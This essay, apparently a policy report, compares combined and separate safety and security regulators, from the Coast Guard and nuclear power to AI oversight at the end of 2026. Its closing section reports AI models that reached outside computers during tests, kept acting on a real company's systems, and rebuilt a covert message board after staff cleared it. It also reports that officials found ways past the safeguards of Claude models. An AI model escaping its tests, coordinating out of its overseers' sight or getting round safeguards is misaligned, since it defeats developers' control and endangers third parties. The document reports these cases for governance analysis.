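According to Cuéllar, Coast Guard spending on environmental protection fell from more than $250 million in 2001 to less than $150 million in 2005. The agency issued about 3.8 safety or environmental rules a year in the last six years of the Clinton administration, 2.6 in the first two years under Bush, and two a year after the move. These numbers are small, and the agency might have issued fewer rules under a president who disliked regulation even if it had not moved. Cuéllar also questioned the reassuring figure on fishing, because officers calculated it only from boats they had boarded. They could board fewer boats and report the same compliance while more fishermen on other boats broke the rules.

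### A law against neglect

Some members of Congress expected the Coast Guard's older work to suffer, so Section 888 of the Homeland Security Act barred the secretary of homeland security from substantially reducing any of the agency's missions. It also required the inspector general to review those missions every year. Under the multitask model, a restriction of this kind is advisable when results are hard to measure.

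The DHS Office of Inspector General's *Annual Review of the United States Coast Guard's Mission Performance (FY 2011)* (2012) shows how hard such a promise is to enforce. It reported that security missions took 91 per cent more hours than before September 2001, and the other missions about 10 per cent more. But the Coast Guard did not report marine safety hours before 2005, so the earlier total apparently contained none. Without the 64,210 hours of marine safety work in 2011, hours for the other missions were 11 to 12 per cent below their old level.

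Even that doesn't prove neglect, because fewer hours didn't always mean worse results. The Coast Guard spent 12 per cent fewer hours than the old level maintaining buoys and other navigation aids, yet the aids were working 98.5 per cent of the time, which was better than the target. The inspector general did not verify the Coast Guard's figures and made no recommendations. A law that protects a mission needs a measure that stays the same from year to year and someone outside the agency to check it.

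The Coast Guard's priorities have continued to shift. Military Times' *Coast Guard hurt drug interdiction by focusing on migrants, GAO says* (2026) reported that hours spent stopping migrants rose by 66 per cent between the 2021 and 2023 financial years, while hours spent stopping drugs fell by 62 per cent. Drug seizures fell from 218 to 112, which the Coast Guard also blamed on a greater need for rescues and on smugglers who had become better at avoiding it. Separating safety from security would not have prevented this shift, because one security task displaced another. Political priority again seems to have mattered more than measurement, since GAO found that the agency had not introduced its new measures for migrant work by July 2025.

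In February 2026 the Coast Guard denied that immigration flights had delayed search and rescue, according to *Coast Guard Pushes Back As Flight Data Sparks Scrutiny* (2026). The Coast Guard reported saving 5,220 lives in 2025, but that isn't enough to tell whether the flights delayed rescues, because it doesn't show how many people were reached too late.

A separate agency has some protection from this kind of competition, because nobody inside it can spend its money on another mission. But a legislature can close it without affecting other missions, much as Congress let the chemical security programme lapse. Inside a joint regulator, a separate budget line for each task would make it harder for managers to move money quietly, but also harder for them to respond when one danger suddenly grew.

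### Agencies with several purposes

The Coast Guard is only one agency, and an unusual one. Carrigan's *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* (2018) compared a broad set of American federal agencies and found that those with more programmes performed worse. It suggests this is largely because these agencies more often have to take conflicting stances towards the same people or companies.

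Because that is a comparison of existing agencies and not an experiment, it can't rule out that Congress gives more programmes to agencies that already have difficult jobs. The explanation also applies only partly to joint regulators. A regulator that checks a plant's fire doors and its fences may lack time for both, and the rules may clash, but it is enforcing rules on the same company in both cases and doesn't have to help that company as well.

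The Minerals Management Service leased seabed to oil companies, collected the government's share of their revenue and enforced safety rules on their rigs. In April 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 workers and starting an enormous oil spill. Critics said that the agency's interest in revenue had made it a weak safety regulator, and by October 2011 the Interior Department had split it into separate bodies for leasing, safety enforcement and revenue.

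*Structured to Fail* (Carrigan 2017) challenges the view that competing missions explain this failure. The book also examines similar explanations of the financial crisis and of Japan's nuclear regulator before Fukushima. Its challenge is compatible with Carrigan's statistical finding, since agencies with many tasks may do worse on average even if the mix of tasks did not cause a particular disaster. Politicians who want more drilling can pressure a separate safety agency too, or refuse to fund enough inspectors.

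Neither the offshore case nor the older nuclear one is a good argument against combining safety with security. A 1954 law required the Atomic Energy Commission to encourage civilian nuclear power as well as license reactors, so strict licensing could slow the industry it was supposed to develop. By the early 1970s, critics, including some of the commission's own experts, accused it of playing down doubts about whether emergency cooling systems would work.

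Congress ended that conflict in 1974 by separating promotion from regulation, giving development work to a new Energy Research and Development Administration and licensing to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In the same law, it deliberately kept safety and security together by creating an office inside the new commission to handle both the safety of nuclear materials and their protection against theft and sabotage. This precedent could support taking AI regulation away from a ministry that promotes the AI industry, but it does not support separating safety from security.

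### What a second agency catches

Suppose an industry has 1,000 dangerous faults and an agency misses 10 per cent of them, or 100. If a second agency checks the same things and also misses 10 per cent, and its mistakes are independent of the first agency's, together they miss only 1 per cent, or ten faults.

Many more faults get past both agencies if they make the same mistakes. If half of each agency's misses have a shared cause, such as a form with no question about a certain chemical, both agencies miss the same 50 faults. Each also independently misses 50 of the other 950, and two or three of these would overlap by chance. About 53 faults, or 5.3 per cent, would therefore get past both. One agency that used the extra money to halve its own misses would do slightly better, at 5 per cent.

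Separate regulators often share weaknesses that can make them miss the same hazard. The EPA and OSHA both left ammonium nitrate off their main accident-prevention lists, so having two agencies did not provide a second check on the fertiliser under those rules. Regulators may also rely on the same threat assessment, read the same company records or hire from the same industry. Two agencies are more useful if they collect their own evidence and train their staff differently, although this makes them harder to coordinate.

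The benefit also depends on both agencies looking for the same faults. If a safety regulator checks only valves and a security regulator checks only locks, nothing is checked twice. Australia's research reactor gets a second check because both nuclear regulators ask about its security. A joint regulator could get much the same benefit by sending two teams that don't see each other's findings until both have finished. It would have to keep both visits even when cancelling one would save money.

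### When more guards make a plant less secure

After September 2001 many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear plants. Sagan's *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) argued that extra guards could make a plant less secure, for three reasons that also apply to extra regulators.

Added protection may share a weakness with the existing protection or introduce a new one. Each extra guard, for example, is another person who might help attackers. If each guard has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so, independently of the others, the chance that at least one will is about 2 per cent in a force of 20 and nearly 6 per cent in a force of 60. The larger force is still better if it stops enough additional attacks, but a plant that considers only outside attackers will overestimate the benefit. An extra regulator similarly gives more people access to a plant's security plans.

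People may also work less carefully when they expect others to do the job. In the earlier example, two independent agencies that each missed 10 per cent of faults together missed 1 per cent. If each relaxed and missed 30 per cent, they would together miss 9 per cent, barely better than one careful agency. At about 32 per cent each, they would do no better than that one agency. The agencies would find this hard to notice, because each could point to faults it had caught and the other had missed.

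Sagan's other reason is overconfidence. Managers who believe a large guard force has made a plant secure may take risks they would otherwise avoid, such as postponing the repair of a fence. A company that has passed two inspections may likewise stop looking for faults itself. No agency can correct for this by doing its own work more carefully, because the company's behavior is what changes.

Bunn, in *Thinking about how many guards will do the job*, replied that these arguments show only that governments should think carefully about the size of a guard force, and don't rule out a substantial benefit from adding guards. Bunn also suggested that an expansion could make guards feel less like valued members of a team, and cited interviews and other information suggesting that this had happened at some American plants after 2001. *How a System Backfires* (Ghaffarzadegan, 2008) simulated adding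 guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that a system could fail in this way, but not how often real systems do.

Regulators should test whether a second agency's check catches faults that the first one misses. An official could leave known, harmless faults in a sample of plants, without telling either agency, and record which ones each agency found. If both kept missing the same faults, the government would be paying twice for nearly the same inspection. Covert tests of airport screening already work much like this.

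### Making two agencies work together

Freeman and Rossi (2012), in *Agency Coordination in Shared Regulatory Space*, argue that merging agencies will not solve the problems of overlapping powers, because lawmakers keep creating overlaps and a merger often replaces one boundary with another. For example, returning airport security to the FAA would separate it from the TSA's work on railways and pipelines. *When we walk in the White House, we're joined at the hip* reports that the average American law gives powers to almost three executive agencies, and that most policymaking between agencies is voluntary.

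Biber (2012), responding to Freeman and Rossi, agreed that there will always be a question of how far to lump decisions together or split them. In *Improving Coordination of Related Agency Responsibilities*, a report for a federal body that advises on government procedure, Freeman and Rossi (2012) do not oppose all fragmentation. They describe several tools for managing it, which differ in cost and in how easily one side can ignore them.

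A duty to consult is the easiest to add to existing law. If a security agency issues 40 orders a year and each needs three days of a safety specialist's time, the reviews take 120 days, a little over half of one person's working year. When a threat is urgent, the delay can matter more than the specialist's salary. The duty fails when the security agency consults too late, or carries out its original plan without considering the advice. Requiring a written answer to each objection would at least leave a record for auditors. A veto is stronger, but the agency that holds it may use it too freely, because it doesn't bear the consequences of the danger that the other agency was trying to reduce.

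Memoranda of understanding let agencies agree on details that a legislature could not foresee, such as who may see which secret document. They are easy to write and change, but also easy to abandon. The British aviation memorandum, for example, lets either side leave with a month's notice. If each pair of agencies needs its own agreement, two agencies need one but six need 15, and somebody has to keep them all up to date.

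Joint rules bind agencies more tightly. In 2010 the EPA and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration issued joint standards for cars, with the EPA responsible for greenhouse gases and NHTSA for fuel economy. Carmakers could plan a single fleet to meet both. A joint rule on security doors could similarly settle the fire and intruder requirements before a plant bought locks. However, the agencies have to agree on the whole text, and each must stay within its own legal powers. Either can hold up a revision, so joint rules suit requirements that change slowly better than responses to new threats.

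A central coordinator, such as a White House office, can see what several agencies are planning and press them to settle disputes. Its small staff may understand safety and security less well than the agencies do, and senior officials tend to lose interest once a crisis has passed. A coordinator without legal powers can do little about gaps in the law, a problem that limited President Obama's working group on chemical plants.

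Congress can write coordination into law so that it doesn't depend on a president's interest. Shah (2018) warns in *Congress's Agency Coordination* that such laws may blur who in the executive branch is accountable and make agencies more independent of the president. Some independence might help a safety regulator under pressure to approve a hasty security measure. But when two agencies must agree on a decision, each can blame the other if a disaster follows. A law that requires joint decisions should therefore name the official who decides when the agencies cannot agree, and set a deadline for the decision.

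## How AI oversight is divided at the end of 2026

Britain and the United States each have a government institute that tests AI models for both safety and security problems, but neither institute can order a developer to change a model. The European Union's AI Office can order such changes. China requires companies to register many AI services before releasing them to the public. In all four places, most of the people who study likely attackers work for other bodies, as they do in nuclear power and aviation.

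| Function | Britain | European Union | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threat assessment | Intelligence agencies, including the National Cyber Security Centre | National governments | NSA and other intelligence agencies | State security bodies and police |
| Rule-making | Sector regulators, under general laws | European Commission, under the AI Act | Mostly voluntary commitments, plus export rules | Cyberspace Administration, with other ministries |
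| Permission to release a model | Not required | Not required | Not normally required, but exports may need a licence | Registration for many public services |
| Testing | AI Security Institute, by agreement | AI Office, which can insist | Commerce Department institute and NSA, by agreement | Companies and test laboratories, with official checks |
| Enforcement | Sector regulators | AI Office | Commerce Department, for exports | Cyberspace Administration and police |

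### Britain's institute changes its name

The British government founded the AI Safety Institute in November 2023 as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Its founding plan listed four things to test: whether a model could help people do harm, how it might affect society, how safe and secure the system itself was, and whether people could lose control of it. The institute therefore worked on security from the start, despite its name.

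On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. A new team would work with the Home Office to study criminal uses of AI, such as fraud and producing child abuse images. The institute would also work more closely with the defence ministry's laboratory and the intelligence agencies. The government announced that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change. Most of its research did stay the same, but its approach to bias changed.

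Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, objected that dropping bias would leave a range of harms unaddressed. Some critics suspected that ministers wanted to please the Trump administration, since Britain and the United States had both declined to sign an international declaration on AI in Paris three days earlier. Ian Hogarth, chair of the AI Security Institute, defended the change and said the institute had focused on security from the start.

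The institute's research since then mostly supports Hogarth. It kept testing whether models could help with weapons and hacking, and kept working on loss of control. In July 2025 it launched the Alignment Project, a fund of about £15 million for research on making AI systems do what people intend, which is a safety subject by most definitions. It even continued some work on society, including an experiment with nearly 77,000 people on how chatbots change political opinions. Birtwistle's narrower point still holds, because someone refused a loan by a biased program must go to the data protection or equality regulator.

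The institute is not a regulator and cannot demand access to a model, block a release or fine anyone. Developers give it access by agreement. If it finds a serious problem, it can tell the developer, warn ministers or publish. It resembles France's former nuclear institute, IRSN, whose experts studied both accidents and sabotage. IRSN, however, advised regulators who could shut down a reactor. Labour's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies that develop the most powerful models, but ministers had not introduced them when they renamed the institute.

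The National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, handles threat assessment separately and publishes judgements on how AI will change hacking. The technology department issued a voluntary code on the cybersecurity of AI in January 2025. British developers can therefore get good advice on both safety and security, but they don't have to follow it unless some general law applies.

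### The European Union's AI Office

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks, under the EU's AI Act. Developers have extra duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training has used more than 10²⁵ calculations. They must test the model, including by attacking it, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents, and protect the model and its computers from cyberattack. One article of the act sets all these duties, so a developer answers to the same office for safety and security.

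Since 2 August 2026 the office has been able to enforce them. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or appoint experts to do so, and require the developer to reduce a risk. The Commission can also restrict a model's sale or withdraw the model from the market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of the developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. One of its three chapters covers safety and security together. It names four risks that developers must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Developers therefore have to consider both misuse and misalignment without first deciding which counts as safety. xAI signed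 only this chapter, and Meta refused to sign the code.

According to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules, a consensus is emerging that developers should write and publish safety frameworks. The European arrangement goes further by letting officials test whether a developer's account of its model is accurate.

The code is weaker on threats because each developer sets its own "security goal", which describes the attackers its defences should stop. These must include insiders, as well as outsiders who don't work for a government. In nuclear power, the state decides which attackers operators must defend against. An AI developer has no more access to intelligence than a nuclear operator, and it saves money by assuming a weaker attacker. The AI Office can challenge the developer's choice, but it has no intelligence service to tell it who is trying to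 steal models.

EU treaties leave national security to each member state, and the AI Act does not cover AI systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. If French intelligence learned of a plan to steal a model from a company in Paris, it could warn the company directly without telling the AI Office. The office could then approve a security goal that French officials already know is too low. The EU's joint regulator therefore depends on up to 27 governments for threat assessment, whereas most joint nuclear regulators depend on one.

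### America's institute loses "safety" too

The Biden administration set up the US AI Safety Institute within the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In October 2024 President Biden made this civilian body the government's main contact for developers who volunteered their models for testing. Specialists with access to secrets would do the work that required it. The NSA would run classified tests of the models' hacking ability, and the Energy Department would test for nuclear and radiological risks.

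Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025 (Transformer, *The moratorium fight continues*). He complained that officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. CAISI stayed in NIST and kept making voluntary agreements with developers. Its new duties included concentrating on demonstrable risks, such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, looking for hidden weaknesses in foreign AI systems, and defending American companies against burdensome rules abroad.

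The centre's tests of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, published in September 2025, illustrate the new emphasis. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow malicious instructions as agents built on leading American models. This security research is useful to anyone choosing a model. But an organisation that both promotes American AI and compares it with foreign products has a conflict of interest, somewhat like the old Atomic Energy Commission's.

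CAISI has no statute of its own. The Great American AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would have given it one, with a director appointed by the commerce secretary to oversee evaluations of American and competing systems, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). Until Congress passes a similar law, the commerce secretary can rename the centre again or change its role without a vote in Congress.

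### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that gave the NSA a larger role. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the order treats AI as both a strategic asset and a new means of attack. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave several agencies 60 days to design a process for testing new models.

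A developer finishing a powerful model can ask the government whether the model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides, using a classified test of the model's hacking ability, after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser and the head of CISA, the cybersecurity agency. If the model is covered, the developer can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, which the developer and the government choose together. This early access is meant to let partners such as banks or power companies use the model to find and fix their own weaknesses before criminals can use it.

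The developer can decline at every step, and the order expressly creates no power to require a licence. EDUCAUSE's *President Trump Signs Executive Order on AI Innovation and Cybersecurity* reported that an earlier draft would have asked developers for up to 90 days of early access. Industry representatives had argued that this would delay their products. The 30 days in the final order run until the model is released to the trusted partners, not to the public, so the government may have a model for more than 30 days before the public does.

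The Commerce Department has a minor part in this process. The agencies designing it had to consult the department through NIST, but the order doesn't list NIST among the bodies the NSA's director must consult before designating a model. This roughly reverses the 2024 arrangement, in which the civilian institute dealt with developers and the NSA supplied a specialised test.

The test's narrow focus on hacking matters as much as who runs it. A model that is mediocre at hacking might never be covered, even if it deceives its developers or could help someone grow a dangerous virus. Outsiders can't judge where the threshold lies because the test is classified, though the government may share its assessments with developers and researchers.

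The agencies' 60-day period ended on 1 August. Two days later, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reported that the administration was asking companies to review the resulting framework.

Protecting models from theft falls mainly under a separate memorandum, which Trump signed on 5 June. It directs national security agencies to adopt AI faster and to guard frontier models and the data centres that run them from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). These agencies are therefore both customers and protectors of the AI companies. They have a strong reason to keep the weights secure but may be less eager to report that a model they want to use is unreliable.

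### Export controls as an emergency brake

Anthropic released the models Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the president's order. Within days the Commerce Department blocked foreign access to both. Chow (2026) reported in *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's newest AI models over security risks* that officials had apparently found ways round the models' safeguards, and that the block forced Anthropic to shut the models down.

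The department's power comes from export-control law. Its Bureau of Industry and Security decides which technologies need a licence to leave the country, and it can impose that requirement on a single company by letter, as it reportedly did here. Giving controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can also count as an export. An online service may not know its customers' nationality, which may be why the measure led to a shutdown rather than just a block on users abroad.

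The US Commerce Department lifted the export restrictions on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day (The Jerusalem Post, *Curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models lifted by US Commerce Department*).

None of this breached the June order. The order rules out a licensing requirement only under its own authority, and another clause preserves every department's existing legal powers. In practice, though, a developer had to wait about two and a half weeks for government approval before it could fully sell a model it had already released.

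Export control also suited the problem poorly. If the safeguards were weak, an American criminal could get round them as easily as a foreign one, but the law gave the department power over exports, not jailbreaks. As when the FAA closed the airspace over El Paso, other people suffered the consequences, here including foreign customers who had done nothing wrong.

### The intelligence director's task force

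At the end of September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a four-point accord with the White House on independent audits and internal controls. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* described the accord as a continuation of self-regulation.

Trump then created a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy and chose Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, to lead it. The Associated Press's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead...* (2026) lists three other members: Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, head of the government's personnel office. The group reports to the president and his chief of staff. None of the four works for the Commerce Department, which houses both CAISI and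 the export-control bureau.

An intelligence chief leads the task force, but it deals with safety as well as security. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it asked the president's council of science advisers to report on three areas: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and other dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability". *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the group had 120 days, which would end in mid-February 2027. The task force also told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026).

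In early December the six companies accepted deadlines for their promises, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and should aim to have held a meeting of independent board members to review compliance.

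These commitments are voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on 31 December and release several models before the auditor reported anything, without breaking its commitment. Each company also hires its own auditor, which gives the auditor a reason to avoid upsetting the company.

The task force is a coordinator, like the White House offices that Freeman and Rossi describe, and has no known legal power to punish a company, though its members have some. The Federal Trade Commission can sue companies that deceive the public, so it might bring a case against a developer that advertised an audit and then skipped it. But the penalty would be for a false statement about safety, not for a dangerous model.

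### Three bills in Congress

Members of Congress want to replace much of this with law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that would each create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models.

| | Sponsors | Who evaluates models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Government can block dangerous models but sets no binding safety standards |
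| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Independent verification organisations | Developers of advanced models need approval before release |
| SAFE AI Act, discussion draft | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, a Republican | Government staff working inside the companies | Models must meet government standards, and the commerce secretary can block release |

The MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing. Hashim and colleagues think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. Developers would at least know in advance when they need permission, which Anthropic did not under export controls.

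The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Its evaluators would test models before internal use as well as before sale. Testing before internal use matters for misalignment because a model could try to escape its developer's control before it has any customers. CAISI could also limit how quickly companies' models gain capabilities and require a specified level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, this would let CAISI ban fully automated AI research. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against other people.

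Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect 18 months after it became law, although the secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost immediately. A developer that releases a major model every five months would release three before the ordinary rules applied. An emergency order could stop any of them, but the government would have to decide whether to issue one without the evidence that embedded evaluators are supposed to provide.

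The FRONTIER Act has changed since Trahan introduced it in July with Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and four other members (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). The July version set duties, including audits and incident reports, according to a developer's size (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026). It would also have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure for frontier models. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, considered that version unusually promising and noted that states would generally have kept their authority over how people use AI. The new bill lets stronger state laws stand, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

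The dispute over state AI laws is also about whether to divide oversight between federal and state regulators. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) argues that a federal AI law should replace state rules because rules that differ by state are costly and confusing. A state regulator can still be a useful second check if the federal regulator loses interest.

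Londono was responding to a framework that Senator Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, published on 7 October. The committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026) presents six principles for dealing with catastrophic risks and other harms. Cantwell favours a federal role in testing, according to Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). The framework is an outline, not a bill, but it may influence what the committee writes because Democrats take control of Congress in January.

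Anthropic had suggested a much lighter law in July 2025. The largest developers would have to publish summaries of their tests and their own plans for managing severe risks, and it would be illegal to lie about following those plans. The companies would do their own evaluations, and nobody would need a licence.

All the stronger proposals need enough skilled evaluators. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) argues that a proposed check before release would be binding only to the extent that CAISI has the staff and tools to keep up. Suppose five developers each release four models a year and each evaluation takes 30 days. That is 600 days of testing a year, so CAISI would need at least two teams working without a break. If three companies finished models in the same week, CAISI would need a third team, or one company would have to wait.

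The institute also suggests that, with only about five frontier developers, government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry of assessors from nothing. This supports the SAFE AI Act's approach over the other two. But the government would have to pay enough to compete with the developers for staff, and staff embedded in a company could come to sympathise with it.

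A regulator in the Commerce Department would still need the NSA or another agency to tell it who might steal a model and how, much as intelligence agencies do for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, because the department collects little intelligence itself. A new law should also settle what happens to the NSA's list of covered models. Otherwise one agency could treat a model as dangerous while the other treated it as ordinary, and the developer would have to work out which judgement mattered.

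### China registers services before release

China's main AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration, which also serves as the office of a Communist Party commission. Since August 2023, it and six other agencies have required companies to assess and register generative AI services that could influence public opinion before offering them to the public. The Cyberspace Administration had registered 346 such services by the end of March 2025.

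The technical standard for these assessments lists 31 risks, from breaches of "core socialist values" to discrimination and violations of privacy. A company must keep a bank of at least 500 questions that its model should refuse to answer, and the model must refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of them. A model that answered 25 out of 500 would therefore meet the requirement. That may be reasonable for offensive remarks, but it would be a poor standard for instructions for a biological weapon, because an attacker needs only one of those 25 answers.

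China's rules use the single word *anquan* for safety, security and political control, and one body handles all three. The police and the Ministry of State Security have their own powers over crime and espionage. China's nearest equivalent to the British institute is the China AI Safety and Development Association, a network of universities and research bodies that began in February 2025. It studies frontier risks and speaks to foreign institutes but doesn't regulate.

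### Civilian, intelligence-led or joint

The sponsors of all three American bills chose a civilian department. The practical argument for this is that Commerce already has CAISI's evaluators and the export-control bureau, and a civilian regulator can publish more of its reasoning. Soghoian complained in December that advice on encryption came from the NSA and not from NIST. That complaint rests on a similar view, that people trust a technical agency more when it doesn't also spy. But civilian control doesn't ensure independence. CAISI answers to a secretary whose job includes promoting American companies, and who could block or release a model for commercial reasons.

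The Trump administration justified the June order by arguing that advanced AI raises national security questions that agencies have to handle together. The NSA has expertise in hacking that a new regulator would take years to build, and it can compare a model's abilities with what foreign attackers are doing now. But this expertise also narrows what the NSA looks for, and the test it controls covers hacking but not biology or misalignment.

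In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success*, Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, expects Clayton to let the six companies form a self-regulatory organisation. It would resemble the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which polices American stockbrokers and which Clayton oversaw as chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission. Under Nguyen's proposal, a "national security bridge", run by an institution such as Sandia National Laboratories, would help the new organisation decide what to measure. A civil society group would do the same for harms to the public, and either could appeal to a government overseer if the companies ignored it.

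Nguyen argues for including outsiders because nobody will trust six companies to define safety and then judge themselves. Nguyen thinks the companies, left alone, would measure whether AI can develop itself, whether it helps with cyber, biological and chemical attacks, and whether people can control it. Security officials would also ask whether a model can produce classified insights, and civil society groups would ask whether it leaks personal information.

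The comparison with stockbrokers is limited, as Nguyen partly acknowledges. The financial body has thousands of members and an independent board, so no single firm can easily control it. An AI body would start with six members, and if one left over an unwelcome rule, the rest would have to either relax the rule or compete with a company that ignored it. Nguyen would also admit banks, hospitals and government laboratories, which would dilute the developers' influence, but only a government overseer with legal powers could stop a developer from leaving.

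In September 2025, Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers of the most advanced AI systems to take part in an Energy Department evaluation programme before release. The programme would combine safety and security testing, covering both loss of control and what adversaries could do with a model. The department is civilian but runs the country's nuclear weapons laboratories, so it already employs scientists with security clearances who know how to test dangerous technology in secret. It has less experience of regulating private companies. It also uses AI heavily in its own research, so if it became the regulator, it would need to separate the staff who evaluate models from those who want to use them.

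## Comparing three designs for an AI regulator

There are three serious designs for an AI regulator: a joint regulator with its own threat analysts, a joint regulator that relies on intelligence agencies for threat assessment, and two regulators with a duty to consult each other. Nobody seems to want two regulators without that duty. Older industries offer some evidence about each of the three designs, but it applies only as far as AI resembles those industries.

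### Where AI differs from older industries

Unlike a reactor, an AI model may look for a way past its own safety systems. In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had reached other organisations' computers during tests. According to Küsters in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, OpenAI staff told a security conference in August that copies of a model in separate tests had started using an internal software tool as a message board to share findings. They said OpenAI cleared the board and fixed the flaws that made it possible, but a model that was still running rebuilt it within two days.

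When an AI model acts against its operators, an engineer who treats the behaviour as a fault will check that the repair holds, while a security specialist will also ask what the model might try next. Regulating such a model takes both skills, which favours combining the safety and security regulators. This case rests mostly on reasoning rather than precedent, because no older product behaves this way. The nearest parallel is a trusted employee who turns against the plant, and the American laboratory programme covers both insider threats and accidents.

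Ordinary users far from the developer can also use AI to do harm. A nuclear regulator oversees a limited number of sites, whereas a popular model has millions of users, many of them abroad. A regulator can check the developer's safeguards, but finding and arresting people who get round them is police work. The older sectors all leave crimes to the police, so the evidence favours keeping that task out of the AI regulator's remit.

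There is an argument for having a joint regulator decide how strict the safeguards should be. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, the company's security team tried to use leading AI models to analyse more than 17,000 logged events. The models' safety filters, which were meant to stop attackers, blocked the work, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and the team switched to a model it could run itself. A regulator responsible only for misuse would have little reason to consider how filters hinder defenders, whereas a joint regulator would have to take this into account.

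Testing how well an AI model can hack shows both how much it could help a criminal and how much damage it could do by itself, whereas testing a car's brakes doesn't show how easy the car is to steal. Separate safety and security regulators would have to share the hacking test or run it twice, which is another argument for combining them. The European Union already combines its expert advice on safety and security. According to the European Commission, a single panel of 60 scientists advises the AI Office on misuse, hacking, developers' own security and emerging risks.

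Few people can run such tests, and the developers employ many of them. Agence Europe reported that only 40 of the AI Office's 140 staff worked on AI safety before its enforcement powers took effect. Suppose examining one model takes eight specialists. One regulator with 40 specialists can examine five models at once, but two regulators with 20 each can examine only four, because each has four people left over. Britain reorganised its nuclear regulator partly to keep scarce specialists, which is some evidence for combining safety and security regulators.

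Concentrated expertise also has a drawback. OpenAI and Anthropic both approached the nonprofit evaluator METR to review their incidents, although OpenAI also brought in another group, Redwood Research. A blind spot in METR's methods could cause both reviews to miss the same problem. A joint regulator could guard against this by sending two teams that work separately.

Models also change faster than rules or organisations. Anthropic's incidents involved three Claude models. The oldest continued after recognising that it had probably reached a real company's systems, while the newest stopped, according to *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). Anthropic warned against drawing firm conclusions from so few cases, but if the difference is real, an inspector's findings about one model may not hold for the next. Fast change favours a joint regulator because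 a single head can settle disagreements quickly, but it also makes reorganisation more disruptive. It is unclear which effect is larger.

### Objections to the nuclear and aviation comparisons

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Critics of the comparison point out that nuclear weapons are a narrow class of military technology, while AI has uses throughout the economy. AI is also digital and hard to detect, private companies do much of the research, and people disagree about how dangerous it is.

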